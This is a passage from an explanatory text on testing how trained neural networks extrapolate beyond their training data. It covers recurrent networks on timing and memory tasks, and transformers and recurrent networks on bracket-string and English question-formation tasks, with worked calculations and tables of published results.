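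A network with separate trajectories shouldn't respond until Set moves its state to the second trajectory. How it responds to a late Set depends on where the first trajectory goes after step 50. The activity of a tanh neuron stays between −1 and 1, so the state can't keep moving in the same direction forever. If it settles at a fixed point, the network is in the same state at every later Set, so the delay before Go is the same. If it enters a limit cycle of P steps, Sets after t and t + P steps produce the same delay. In Turner and colleagues' example of this algorithm, the first trajectory was almost circular, and the longer trials showed that it was a limit cycle.

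The table gives predictions for three simplified networks and a perfect timer. The 60-step cycle and 55-step settling time are made-up values.

| Network | Set comes after 80 steps | Set never comes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect timer | Go 80 steps after Set | no response |
| Separate trajectories, first one a 60-step cycle | Go 20 steps after Set | no response |
| Separate trajectories, first one settles at step 55 | Go 55 steps after Set | no response |
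| One shared trajectory | Go before Set, about 50 steps after Ready | Go about 50 steps after Ready |

Presenting Set at 80 steps separates all four networks. At 115 steps, the cycling network would be in the same state as at step 55, so it would respond after 55 steps, like the network that settles, and the two could not be told apart. Leaving out Set separates only the shared-trajectory network from the rest. Even that prediction assumes that the cycling network's output stays at zero throughout the cycle, which training tests only for the part covered in the first 50 steps.

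Presenting another Set after the response is a different kind of test, because neither algorithm determines the result. Training trials continued for at least 70 steps after Go, with a correct output of zero, but never included another Set. The network will respond again if its state has settled where Set leads back to a timing trajectory, but otherwise it may not. Two networks that use the same algorithm within a trial can therefore differ on this test. Turner and colleagues' example with separate trajectories did respond to an additional Set.

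### Reducing a network to a graph

Comparing 400 networks by looking at plots would be slow and subjective. Turner and colleagues instead wrote a program that reduces each network to a small directed graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. They call the result the network's reduced dynamics. The program works as follows:

1. It starts the network in a chosen state and runs it with no input. Each state along the way becomes a node, labelled with the network's output, and an arrow leads to the next state.
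2. It returns to the states at which the task could supply an input, applies the pulse, and records the state immediately afterwards.
3. From each of these new states, it runs the network with no input until the activity repeats or almost stops. The new branch joins the graph through an arrow labelled with the input.
4. It checks whether the new branch converges with an existing one and, if so, merges them.
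5. It compresses the graph by removing nodes that add no information about inputs and outputs.

Applying every input at every state would create too many branches to manage. The program therefore follows the order of the task, with one Ready and one Set per trial, but lets the periods without input run much longer than in training.

For the merging step, the program compares pairs of states from the two branches. The score for states h₁ and h₂ is

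score = 2‖h₁ − h₂‖ / (q₁ + q₂),

where q₁ and q₂ are the distances that each state moves in its next step. The score measures the gap between two states in units of their average speed. If the states are 0.02 apart and each moves 0.1 per step, the score is 0.2, so the gap is a fifth of a step. The program merges two branches when a run of successive pairs scores below a threshold. It compares branches that contain a cycle only with other cyclic ones. A lower threshold keeps more detail, so the number of different graphs depends partly on this setting.

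Compression applies a list of local rules, each covering a pattern of up to four nodes, until no rule applies. In the final graph, a node stands for a region of states with the same output and the same possible pasts and futures. The graph shows which events can follow which, but it no longer records how long anything takes, so it can't show that a network reproduces intervals correctly.

A simplified graph for the shared trajectory has three nodes: rest, timing and Go. Ready leads from rest to timing. Set is a loop from timing back to itself, because it only moves the state along the same trajectory. With no input, timing leads to Go. The graph therefore has a route from Ready to Go that doesn't pass through Set, which predicts the early response when Set is late or missing.

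A graph with separate trajectories has two timing nodes, and only Set leads from the first to the second. If the first has a loop that needs no input, the activity there repeats until Set arrives, so the response delay should rise and fall in a repeating pattern as Set comes later. Merging can also reveal the effect of inputs that the program never tried. If the activity after Go converges with a branch from which Set leads to another Go, the graph predicts a response to a second Set.

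### How many types there were

The 400 networks for each task produced only a few common types of graph. For interval reproduction, four types covered 93% of the networks, and for interval discrimination, four types covered 88%. For delayed discrimination, the eight most common types covered only 69%.

Turner and colleagues also trained two other network designs on interval reproduction, the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and long short-term memory (LSTM), which have learned gates that control how much of the old state to keep at each step. In each design, five types covered 87% of the networks. Some types appeared in all three designs, but in different proportions. The most common type among the GRU networks did not occur in any of the 400 ordinary networks. By the 95% bound from the previous section, an ordinary training run would produce that type less than about 0.75% of the time, so training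 more seeds of the ordinary design would have been a poor way to find it.

To build the graphs, the researchers had to run each network far beyond its training trials. This isn't possible with an animal's brain, so they tested whether activity within the training range could predict a network's type. For each network they measured features such as the curvature of the trajectory between Ready and Set, its speed at the end, and how closely the trajectories for the two periods matched. They trained a classifier on 90% of the networks, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 50 times with different splits.

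For interval reproduction, Turner and colleagues report that the classifier reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.37, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It often confused two of the four main types, which behave similarly within the training range and differ only after Go. For interval discrimination, it could distinguish networks with limit cycles from those without. Activity during training trials therefore partly predicts how a network will extrapolate, but the researcher still needs to run the extrapolation test.

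### When networks converge on one solution

Maheswaranathan and colleagues had found much less variety in 2019, when they trained thousands of recurrent networks on a few standard neuroscience tasks while varying the design and settings. According to Turner and colleagues, the shape of the activity differed considerably between designs, but the underlying computation was largely universal. The networks tended to arrive at the same arrangement of fixed points.

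Turner and colleagues call the two results "superficially opposite" and suggest that they differ because of the choice of tasks and because their own study tested networks on unexpected inputs. They conjecture that the 2019 tasks required an informative output at every moment, whereas their own required one only at the end of a trial, which leaves the network free to do many things before then.

They also trained networks on one of the earlier tasks, context-dependent integration. The network receives two streams of numbers and a cue that shows which stream to add up. All their networks solved it with an approximate line attractor, a line of fixed points where the state's position records the running total. They then tested the networks on five unusual input patterns, each designed to add up to zero at the end.

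The errors on these patterns varied widely, even among networks with very low training error, but all the networks used the same kind of solution. Long training reduced the variation in steps without removing it. Unexpected inputs revealed different kinds of solution on some tasks but not on this one, so the disagreement must depend on the task as well as the inputs.

Huang and colleagues found that networks extrapolate more alike when a task has more output channels, which gives some support to the conjecture about outputs. But the MemoryPro task in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* doesn't fit it. In MemoryPro, the network sees an angle, remembers it during a delay and reports it when a cue disappears. The output doesn't depend on the angle until the end, so the conjecture suggests that networks would find a variety of solutions.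 Yet ordinary networks, trained with ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights, consistently stored the angle on a ring of fixed points. The timing of the response may also matter, since MemoryPro has a cue for when to respond, while in interval reproduction the network has to produce the timing itself.

### Testing memory with a longer delay

In delayed discrimination, the network has to store the size of the first pulse until the second arrives. One of Turner and colleagues' example networks settled near a different fixed point for each size, while another entered a different limit cycle for each size. Because the delay varied in training, the second pulse could arrive at any phase of the cycle, but this network still learned to answer correctly. Its output showed no sign of the cycle within the training range, but its answers oscillated with larger pulses and longer delays.

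Testing at a single longer delay could easily miss this, as testing at step 8 did for the repeating two-neuron network. The test needs a series of delays spaced closely enough to detect a cycle.

Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, ran a longer-delay test on 1,524 networks of 1,000 neurons each. The networks received two noisy stimuli derived from handwritten 0s and 1s, each followed by a delay of 50 steps, and then had to output the sum. To identify each network's mechanism, they let it keep running without further input after the first delay.

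| What the activity did after the delay | Number of networks |
|---|---|
| Stayed at a fixed point that stored the memory | 703 |
| Drifted to a fixed point unrelated to the memory | 534 |
| Entered a limit cycle | 182 |
| Did one or the other of the last two, depending on the stimulus | 105 |

The second group stored its memories on slow manifolds, surfaces in the state space along which activity drifts slowly enough to preserve the information for a while. The researchers lengthened the delay before the second stimulus to as much as five times its trained length. Networks with a fixed point for each memory were unaffected. Those with slow manifolds retained the memory for up to about twice the trained delay and then gradually lost it.

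A test at 75 steps would therefore have shown little difference between the two groups, although 75 steps is well outside the training range. The success of the fixed-point networks is also less informative than it looks, because the researchers had classified them as fixed-point networks for keeping their activity in place when left to run, so they were bound to retain the memory for longer. The classification did not determine how long the slow manifolds would last, so measuring that is more useful for planning a test.

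When the researchers added noise to the first stimulus, the ranking from the long-delay test reversed. The fixed-point networks failed with modest noise, because it could push the state towards the fixed point for the wrong memory. Networks with slow manifolds had no competing fixed points nearby and tolerated much more noise. The ranking can therefore depend on whether the test uses long delays or noisy inputs, so a researcher shouldn't treat either result as a general measure of extrapolation.

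### How the training delay affects the mechanism

Kurtkaya and colleagues found that the length of the delay in training helps determine which mechanism appears. They trained over 35,000 recurrent networks, most of them on a task with two cues, each with its own output channel. The network received a cue for 30 milliseconds and, after a fixed delay, had to respond on the matching channel for 50 milliseconds. Slow points appeared mainly when the delay was short, and longer delays favoured limit cycles. Adding a period after the response left limit cycles as the only mechanism. The same change had favoured them in the simpler task from the first section.

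Two simplified models help explain the effect of delay. The slow-point model has one variable, x, which starts at zero and changes at the rate

dx/dt = x² + r.

When r is small and positive, x moves very slowly at first and then shoots upwards, which triggers the response. The solution x(t) = √r tan(√r t) becomes infinite at t = π/(2√r), so a response after a delay T requires r = π²/(4T²).

The limit-cycle model follows x(t) = sin(2πrt) and responds when x turns negative, at t = 1/(2r), so a delay of T requires r = 1/(2T). Doubling the delay from 10 to 20 time units lowers the required r from 0.025 to 0.006 in the slow-point model, but only from 0.05 to 0.025 in the limit-cycle model.

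If an optimiser step takes r too far below its target, the response comes after the end of the trial. Small changes to r then have no effect on the loss, so the gradient is zero and learning stops. The calculated maximum learning rate that avoids this scales with the delay T as T⁻⁴ to T⁻⁵ for slow points and as T⁻² to T⁻³ for limit cycles. Doubling a long delay therefore divides the maximum by 16 to 32 for slow points and by 4 to 8 for limit cycles. At a given learning rate, only the limit cycle remains learnable for some range of delays.

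In the trained networks, the largest usable learning rate fell with an exponent of about 2.4, within the range predicted for limit cycles. With the added period after the response, the exponent was about 1.6.

In this task, no signal marks the end of the delay, so a researcher can't lengthen the delay by withholding one. The equivalent test is to keep the network running after the trial ends, when limit cycles repeat and slow-point networks settle.

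Kurtkaya and colleagues used this difference to classify the networks in their large experiment. They recorded activity after the trial for as long as the trial had lasted, and classified a network as a limit cycle if the standard deviation of that activity was at least 0.1. Because this classification is an extrapolation test, activity after the trial can't also serve as independent evidence for the mechanism. A slowly decaying oscillation could also pass the threshold without being a limit cycle. For some smaller examples, whose dynamics reduce to two variables, the researchers mapped how the state moves from every point and could see the cycles and slow points directly.

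### Memories without fixed points

It would be easy to conclude that a network that still remembers after a very long delay must have a fixed point for each memory. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* provides evidence against this. The researchers first trained a reference network in the usual way. They then trained a second network with the loss

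L′ = L + λS,

where L is the ordinary task loss, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and S measures how well a linear formula can predict the reference network's activity from the new network's activity. They trained a third network with a penalty for resembling either of the first two.

Any two networks that give correct answers must share the part of their activity that drives the output, so the researchers removed that part before computing S. They chose to have S measure how well the new network predicts the reference network. If S had measured the reverse, the new network could have lowered the penalty by keeping the same solution and adding a lot of irrelevant activity.

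On context-dependent integration, MemoryPro and a task that involves remembering the last pulse on each of three channels, the alternative networks stored information in oscillating activity. The researchers compared them with ordinary networks under unfamiliar conditions:

- On context-dependent integration, the third network did moderately better than the ordinary ones when the inputs were very noisy, and it also coped with longer trials.
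- On the three-channel task, most networks performed almost identically, but the third did somewhat better at high noise.
- On MemoryPro, the second network did significantly better when noise and memory load were both high, and significantly worse when the load was low. The third never beat the ordinary networks.

Under conditions like those in training, the ordinary networks usually did better. The comparison also includes only one or two alternative networks, against a population of ordinary ones, so it doesn't show how the method's solutions typically extrapolate. But a single network is enough to show that handling longer trials doesn't require a line attractor.

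In the MemoryPro test, the researchers increased the memory load by lengthening the delay and shortening the stimulus by the same amount. A network could therefore do well on those trials because it remembers for longer or because it reads a brief stimulus more accurately. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to lengthen the delay while keeping the stimulus the same length.

### Efficiency, noise and the go signal

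Qian and Pehlevan examined what leads a network to develop one kind of memory rather than another. They trained networks to minimise a combination of weight size and total activity. Pressure for small weights led to the persistent pattern that ordinary training produces, while pressure for low activity led to the chains that amplify the signal just before the readout.

These two solutions make very different predictions for a longer delay. Suppose both networks are linear and both output exactly 1 at the trained delay of 10 time units. If the persistent pattern fades at a rate of 0.01 per unit, the output at 20 units is e^(−0.1), or about 0.90. Now take a chain of ten stages. In the version that Qian and Pehlevan analyse, every stage decays at a rate of N/τ, where N is the number of stages and τ is the trained delay. If the delay is m times the trained one, the output is

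m^(N−1) e^(−N(m−1)).

With ten stages, this is 0.26 at 1.5 times the trained delay and 0.02 at twice the trained delay. Even a modest extension of the delay separates the two networks, whereas Ghazizadeh and Ching's slow manifolds required more than doubling it.

Low activity also has a cost. Let x(t) be the activity at time t after an input of size 1, and let q(t) measure how much a small push to each neuron at that time would change the final output. In a linear network, the product q(t)ᵀx(t) equals the final output, so it must be 1 throughout the delay. If x is small, q has to be large, and a small disturbance has a large effect. Adding up the squared sizes of x and q over time gives two totals, E_x and E_q, which satisfy

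E_x E_q ≥ τ².

Doubling the delay quadruples the smallest possible product. A network that must remember for longer therefore needs more activity, greater sensitivity to noise, or both. This exact limit applies only to linear networks, but networks with tanh neurons showed a similar trade-off. Their stable fixed points disappeared once the pressure for low activity became strong enough.

Qian and Pehlevan's result about noise need not contradict Ghazizadeh and Ching's, in which the networks with persistent fixed points were the fragile ones, because the two studies added noise in different places. Ghazizadeh and Ching added it to the stimulus, where it could send the state to the wrong fixed point. Qian and Pehlevan added it to the neurons throughout the trial, so a network that amplifies its signal late also amplifies the noise.

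Qian and Pehlevan also ran a longer-delay test on networks trained on a task from mouse experiments. The network received a "left" or "right" cue, waited for a fixed delay and responded after a go signal. In the test trials, the researchers delayed the go signal or left it out. Only networks trained with noise in their neurons kept a stable record of the choice through the longer delay, as mice do on such trials. A researcher who trained the same networks without noise could have mistakenly attributed their short-lived memories to the task instead of a setting in the training procedure.

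## Worked case: bracket strings and English questions in transformers

Both tests in this section use an ambiguous training set, one that fits both a simple rule about number or order and a hierarchical rule, which depends on how some parts of the input nest inside others. One test uses strings of brackets, which are easy to check by hand, and the other uses English questions.

### Two rules for brackets

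In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit all the training data. EQUAL-COUNT labels a string true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, in any order. NESTED also requires the brackets to pair up properly, as they do in arithmetic.

Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. Then the conditions for answering true are

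EQUAL-COUNT: o(n) = c(n)

NESTED: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

You can apply both rules by hand with a running total that goes up by 1 at each opening bracket and down by 1 at each closing one. For the string "())(" the total goes 1, 0, −1, 0. It ends at zero, so EQUAL-COUNT gives true, but it drops below zero at the third bracket, so NESTED gives false. For ")(" the total goes −1, 0, so EQUAL-COUNT again gives true and NESTED false.

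Every string that satisfies NESTED also satisfies EQUAL-COUNT, so the two rules disagree only when the counts are equal and the order is wrong. The researchers kept all such strings out of training. Half the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. The training strings had even lengths of up to 40 brackets, and the researchers trained each network for five passes over 200,000 different strings. The OOD test used 1,000 strings that satisfy only EQUAL-COUNT. The researchers scored the answers by NESTED, so a network that follows NESTED gets 100% and one that follows EQUAL-COUNT gets 0%.

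The correct answer under NESTED is false for all 1,000 test strings, so a network that answers false to anything unfamiliar would also score 100%. Li and colleagues report that networks tend to answer false to the OOD strings early in training, probably because the false training strings are much more varied than the true ones. An unfamiliar string that both rules label true would be the obvious control, but it would need more than 40 brackets, and some of them would be in positions that never occurred in training.

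### The 270 networks

Li and colleagues trained networks with one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. They set weight decay to 0, 0.001 or 0.01. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so weights that do little to lower the loss fall toward zero. For each of the 18 combinations, they trained 15 networks, using five sets of starting weights and three orders of the data. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings from the training distribution.

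Their OOD scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

| Layers | Networks | OOD accuracy, scored by NESTED |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 at exactly 0%, 18 at about 55% |
| 2 | 90 | most often around 90%, with 2% of networks below 20% |
| 3 | 90 | widely spread, with 20 networks below 10% and 13 at 90% or more |

Li and colleagues conclude that networks follow one rule or another rather than forming a continuum. The 66 networks that followed EQUAL-COUNT without exception support this, but only 28 scored 90% or more, and only three labelled every OOD string false. By the researchers' own measure, 53% of the networks settled below 20% or above 80% before training ended. For many of the others, "follows NESTED" can only mean that the network is closer to NESTED than to EQUAL-COUNT.

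Among networks with the same settings, changing only the random starting weights or only the random order of the training data could shift out-of-distribution accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

### A rule that nobody had listed

The researchers plotted the networks so that those with similar OOD answers were close together. Besides the two groups they expected, they found 18 networks that gave nearly identical answers and scored about 55%. These networks answered true if the string began with an opening bracket and false if it began with a closing one. Li and colleagues call this rule FIRST-SYMBOL.

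| String | Where it occurs | EQUAL-COUNT | NESTED | FIRST-SYMBOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | training | true | true | true |
| `((()` | training | false | false | true |
| `)))(` | training | false | false | false |
| `())(` | OOD test | true | false | true |
| `)(` | OOD test | true | false | false |

If every OOD string had started with an opening bracket, like "())(", these 18 networks would have answered true to all of them, and the researchers would have classified them as following EQUAL-COUNT. With only strings like ")(", the same networks would have appeared to follow NESTED. The test must therefore include both kinds of string, even though EQUAL-COUNT gives true and NESTED gives false for both kinds.

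The score of 55% comes from the mix of test strings. Of all the strings with k opening and k closing brackets, half begin with a closing one, and a share 1/(k + 1) are properly nested. The properly nested strings all begin with an opening bracket, so once they are removed, the share that begins with a closing bracket rises to

(k + 1) / (2k).

For k = 10, a typical value here, this is 55%, which a researcher who saw only the score could easily have mistaken for guessing. The score isn't enough to identify the rule either. Some two- and three-layer networks also passed through 55% during training, but their individual answers in the saved copies did not follow the first bracket.

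### A leftover circuit

The 18 networks can't have been using FIRST-SYMBOL on the training distribution, because they scored at least 99% and that rule would score about 75%. It classifies every true string correctly, since those all begin with an opening bracket, but it misclassifies half of the false ones.

Li and colleagues suggest that the cause is a vestigial circuit, a part of the network that does a job useful early in training but unnecessary later. On this account, the network first learns to look at the first bracket, then learns to count, and suppresses the old circuit on strings like those in training. The training data contains no strings with equal counts in the wrong order, so the network isn't trained to suppress the old circuit on them.

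Two observations support the idea. All 18 networks had one layer and no weight decay, and earlier research suggests that weight decay removes circuits a network no longer needs. Many one-layer networks that ended with EQUAL-COUNT also appeared to go through a FIRST-SYMBOL phase during training. The researchers could check individual answers only at the five points where they had saved copies of each network. At those points, one-layer networks that scored between 54% and 56% almost always answered by the first bracket.

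A simpler description fits the same answers. Suppose a network answers true when the counts are equal and the first bracket is an opening one. This rule is always right on the training distribution, because every properly nested string begins with an opening bracket. On the OOD strings the counts are always equal, so only the first bracket matters. The network would then follow one rule everywhere, a partial version of NESTED that checks the order only at the first position.

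The combined rule and the leftover-circuit account predict the same answer for every string in training or in the test, so those answers can't show which is right. The effect of weight decay fits both, since a network that counts correctly doesn't need to check the first bracket. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to look inside the network for something that suppresses the first-bracket signal when the counts are unequal.

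### Depth and weight decay

Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 followed FIRST-SYMBOL. None of the other 240 networks did. A researcher who always used weight decay would have missed the rule, however many seeds they trained. An earlier section gives the number of seeds needed to see a rule that is rare but does occur under the training setup used.

No one-layer network learned NESTED. Two-layer networks leaned towards it more than three-layer ones, so the preference for hierarchy rose with depth and then fell. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) reports the same pattern on two other datasets. The number of attention heads made no significant difference.

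Weight decay made networks with the same settings more alike. It pushed one- and three-layer networks towards EQUAL-COUNT and two-layer networks towards NESTED. If weight decay favours simple solutions, as people often say, then which of these two rules counts as simpler must depend on the number of layers.

Networks could settle on EQUAL-COUNT as soon as they mastered the training distribution, but those that settled on NESTED often did so much later. If the researchers had stopped training when in-distribution accuracy levelled off, they would probably have found fewer networks that followed NESTED.

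### Attention heads that track nesting

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether they could predict a network's OOD rule from its internals on ordinary strings. The network gives its answer at an end marker after the last bracket, so they looked at each attention head's weights from that marker to each bracket.

Li and colleagues call a position a violation if the string up to that point has more closing than opening brackets. In their example "())()(", the running total goes 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, 0, so the third and fifth brackets are violations. A head favours violations on a string if, for some threshold, the weight on every violation is at or above it and the weight on every other bracket is below it. Weights of 0.10, 0.12, 0.25, 0.11, 0.24 and 0.10 would qualify, with a threshold of 0.2. A head favours non-violations if the pattern is reversed.

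A hierarchical head does one or the other on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of bracket. Such strings occur in the training distribution, where they can be false strings with unequal counts. Most hierarchical heads belong to one of two types:

- A violation-detecting head consistently favours violations.
- A sign-matching head favours violations if the string ends with more closing than opening brackets, and non-violations if it doesn't.

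Of the networks with a hierarchical head, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both.

The researchers then predicted that any network with at least one hierarchical head on in-distribution strings would follow NESTED on the OOD strings, which they defined as scoring above 50%. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed NESTED. But only 68% of the networks that followed NESTED had a hierarchical head. No one-layer network had one. A hierarchical head is therefore good evidence that a network will follow NESTED, but lacking one is much weaker evidence that it won't.

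Knowing a network's settings can be more useful than looking inside it. The researchers scored each predictor by how often it ranked a random NESTED network above a random network of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5. They fitted the predictors on 150 networks and tested them on the other 120.

| Information used | Other networks with the same settings available | Combination of depth and weight decay not seen before |
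|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head present | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the fitted data included networks with the same settings, those settings alone gave the best predictions. For a new combination of depth and weight decay, the settings were almost useless, but the internal measures still worked moderately well. The general statistics, such as the largest weight in each head, did slightly better than the hierarchical heads and required no theory about nesting. So although the hierarchical heads are easy to interpret, they are not the only sign of the rule.

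### What ablation changed

A head can predict a rule without helping to carry it out. To test whether the networks depended on their attention patterns, Li and colleagues removed the patterns by making every head attend equally to all the preceding symbols. They left the rest of the network unchanged.

The ablation lowered OOD accuracy in networks with violation-detecting heads, as we would expect if those heads help to apply NESTED. But it raised OOD accuracy in networks with sign-matching heads, even though these heads were about as strongly associated with NESTED as the violation-detecting ones.

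One possible reason is that every OOD string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a sign-matching head directs attention to the non-violations and away from the brackets that break the rule. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads are either a side effect of learning NESTED or malfunction on unfamiliar strings. The researchers reject the idea that the heads are leftovers, because sign-matching heads were more common with weight decay than without it.

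Because the main ablation removed all attention patterns at once, another head could have caused the change. The researchers therefore ablated heads one at a time, and also replaced each pattern with its average over the test strings. The effects were smaller with single heads but went in the same directions.

The result depends on how the researchers classify the heads. The opposite effects appear when they classify heads by their behaviour on the OOD strings. When they used in-distribution behaviour instead, ablation tended to lower OOD accuracy for both types. One reason may be that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching in-distribution switched to detecting violations on the OOD strings. The finding that some heads suppress the rule therefore applies to heads that are sign-matching on the OOD strings, not to every head that is sign-matching in-distribution.

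The same ablation lowered accuracy on the training distribution by an average of only 0.6 percentage points. Across networks, the correlation between the in-distribution effect and the OOD effect was only 0.24. A researcher who ablated the heads and tested only strings from the training distribution could have concluded that attention patterns don't matter, although they matter a great deal on the OOD strings.

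Li and colleagues suggest that networks contain backup circuits that make up for the damage on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones. The correlation may also be low partly because nearly every network still scored close to 99% in distribution, which left little variation for the OOD effects to correlate with. In either case, if ablating a part changes nothing in distribution, that is weak evidence that the part is irrelevant to OOD behaviour. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) do predict OOD behaviour from parts with a demonstrated causal role. A later section covers their method.

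### Turning statements into questions

The English test comes from a debate about how children learn grammar. To turn "The zebra does chuckle" into a question, a speaker moves the auxiliary (helping) verb "does" to the front. A child who hears only simple questions could learn either of two rules. MOVE-FIRST moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and MOVE-MAIN moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the rules, yet all learn MOVE-MAIN, so people must have an innate bias towards hierarchical rules.

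McCoy, Frank and Linzen used the same ambiguity to test neural networks in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020). In the statement "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", the main verb is "chuckle" and its auxiliary is "do", but the first auxiliary is "don't", in the clause "that don't dance".

| Rule | Question |
|---|---|
| MOVE-MAIN (hierarchical) | Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle? |
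| MOVE-FIRST (linear) | Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle? |

In training, the networks turned some statements into questions and copied others unchanged, depending on a marker at the end. The question examples never had a clause with its own auxiliary between the subject and the main verb, so both rules always gave the same answer. The statements to copy did include such clauses. The networks had therefore seen the sentence structure used at test time, but had not been trained to turn sentences with that structure into questions.

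Most networks made other mistakes on the OOD questions, such as stopping early or confusing similar words, and few produced the exact sentence that either rule predicts. So the researchers scored only the first word, which is enough to tell the rules apart when the two auxiliaries differ. For most kinds of network, the first word was one of the two auxiliaries over 98% of the time. The researchers also left out sentences with one singular and one plural auxiliary, because a network could get those right by matching the auxiliary to the subject.

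McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of each of nine designs, which combined three types of recurrent network with three types of attention. Attention gives the network access to its states for earlier words as it produces the question. Location-based attention selects where to look without using the contents of those states, while content-based attention uses them. The table gives the median percentage of OOD questions that began with the main auxiliary.

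| Recurrent network | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | failed the training task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

No single component determines which rule a network learns. Compared with location-based attention, content-based attention was associated with more MOVE-MAIN answers in simple networks but far fewer in GRUs. The seed also mattered, as the share of MOVE-MAIN answers ranged from 17% to 90% across the 100 simple networks with content-based attention.

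The gap between the GRU and the LSTM may arise partly because the LSTM can count words more easily, which helps it find the first auxiliary. Part of an LSTM's state can grow without limit, while a GRU's state stays between −1 and 1. When McCoy and colleagues limited the LSTM's state in the same way, its score with location-based attention rose from 5% to 43%. Removing the limit from the GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%.

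### One task is not enough

A network that moves the main auxiliary might tend to learn hierarchical rules in general, or only on this task. McCoy and colleagues therefore added a task with the same structure, in which the network changes a past-tense sentence to the present tense. For "My zebra by the yaks swam", the hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with "zebra" and gives "swims". The linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun, "yaks", and gives "swim".

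Every ordinary recurrent design followed the linear rule here, including the two that had preferred MOVE-MAIN. Their median scores were between 0% and 4%. Only one design followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks, scoring 99% and 94%. It received the correct grammatical tree of each sentence and processed the words in the order of that tree. When the researchers gave it incorrect trees, its scores fell to 5% and 7%.

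When the training data supported only the linear rule, this design learned it just as well as it had learned the hierarchical rule. Its results on the ambiguous data therefore reflect its inductive bias, not a limit on what it can compute.

Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs on brackets, and every one scored above 60%, closer to NESTED than to EQUAL-COUNT. They describe LSTMs as inherently hierarchical, but the LSTMs in the question test almost always followed the linear rule. Both results can hold if the preference depends on the task, so here too it is safer to say which rule a design follows on each task than to call the design hierarchical.

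### Why some runs never settle

Early studies concluded that ordinary transformers fail tests like these. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* reports that they can switch to the hierarchical rule long after they have mastered the training distribution, which it calls structural grokking. The earlier studies underestimated transformers because they stopped training too soon.

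Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, traced much of the remaining variation to the training data. They trained transformers on questions, with 50 seeds per dataset. They kept the ambiguous question examples the same and changed only the statements that the transformers had to copy.

The rule the networks learned for questions depended mainly on where the extra clause appeared in the statements they copied. In a centre-embedded sentence, such as "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here", a clause separates the subject from its verb. In a right-branching sentence, the clause comes at the end and the subject stays next to its verb. None of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule without centre-embedded statements to copy, but most networks that copied only centre-embedded statements strongly favoured it. Every network scored 100% in-distribution, whichever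 statements it copied.

Mixtures gave less predictable results. Replacing as little as 1% of the centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones made the hierarchical rule much less likely. In many runs on mixed data, OOD accuracy kept swinging up and down while in-distribution accuracy stayed perfect. The researchers measured these swings by testing each network every 2,000 training steps and averaging the size of the changes:

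TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc(t) − Acc(t − 1)|.

TV stands for total variation, |T| is the number of tests and Acc(t) is the OOD accuracy at test t. If the accuracy goes from 10% to 90% to 20% to 80%, the three changes are 80, 70 and 60 percentage points, and their average is 70. A network that stays at 0% or at 100% has a total variation of zero.

Whatever the mixture, all the stable runs ended at either 0% or 100%, so each followed only one of the rules. The mixture affected how likely a run was to learn each rule and how many runs became stable. With a mixture, two stable runs that differed only in their seed could learn opposite rules.

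A final score near 50% can therefore come from a network that is still switching between rules and would have scored very differently a few thousand steps earlier. A score of 95% from an unstable run is no more trustworthy. A researcher can check for instability by saving several checkpoints late in training and running the OOD test on each.

According to *Sometimes I am a Tree*, *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) showed that the linear and hierarchical rules can coexist in a network and compete during training. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* searches for each rule by pruning, which means removing parts of a trained network and testing what remains. In one control, the researchers added 10,000 training examples that fit only the linear rule. Pruning then found no smaller network that both followed the hierarchical rule and stayed accurate in-distribution. These results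 make the leftover-circuit explanation for brackets more plausible, though they don't show that the 18 FIRST-SYMBOL networks contain a leftover circuit.

### Varied examples and memorised structures

Qin and colleagues also varied how many sentence structures appeared among the centre-embedded statements, while keeping the total number of statements at 50,000. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" count as one structure because only the words differ.

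With fewer than five structures, training was stable but most networks did not consistently follow either rule. Between about 5 and 20 structures, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule. The same three stages appeared when the data favoured the linear rule.

The networks whose training data contained only one centre-embedded structure applied the hierarchical rule to questions with that structure or a similar one, but they scored about 25%, the level of guessing, on very different structures. If all the OOD sentences had shared the structure from training, these networks would have appeared to follow MOVE-MAIN in general. A test of this kind should therefore include structures that appear nowhere in training, even among the statements the networks learned to copy.

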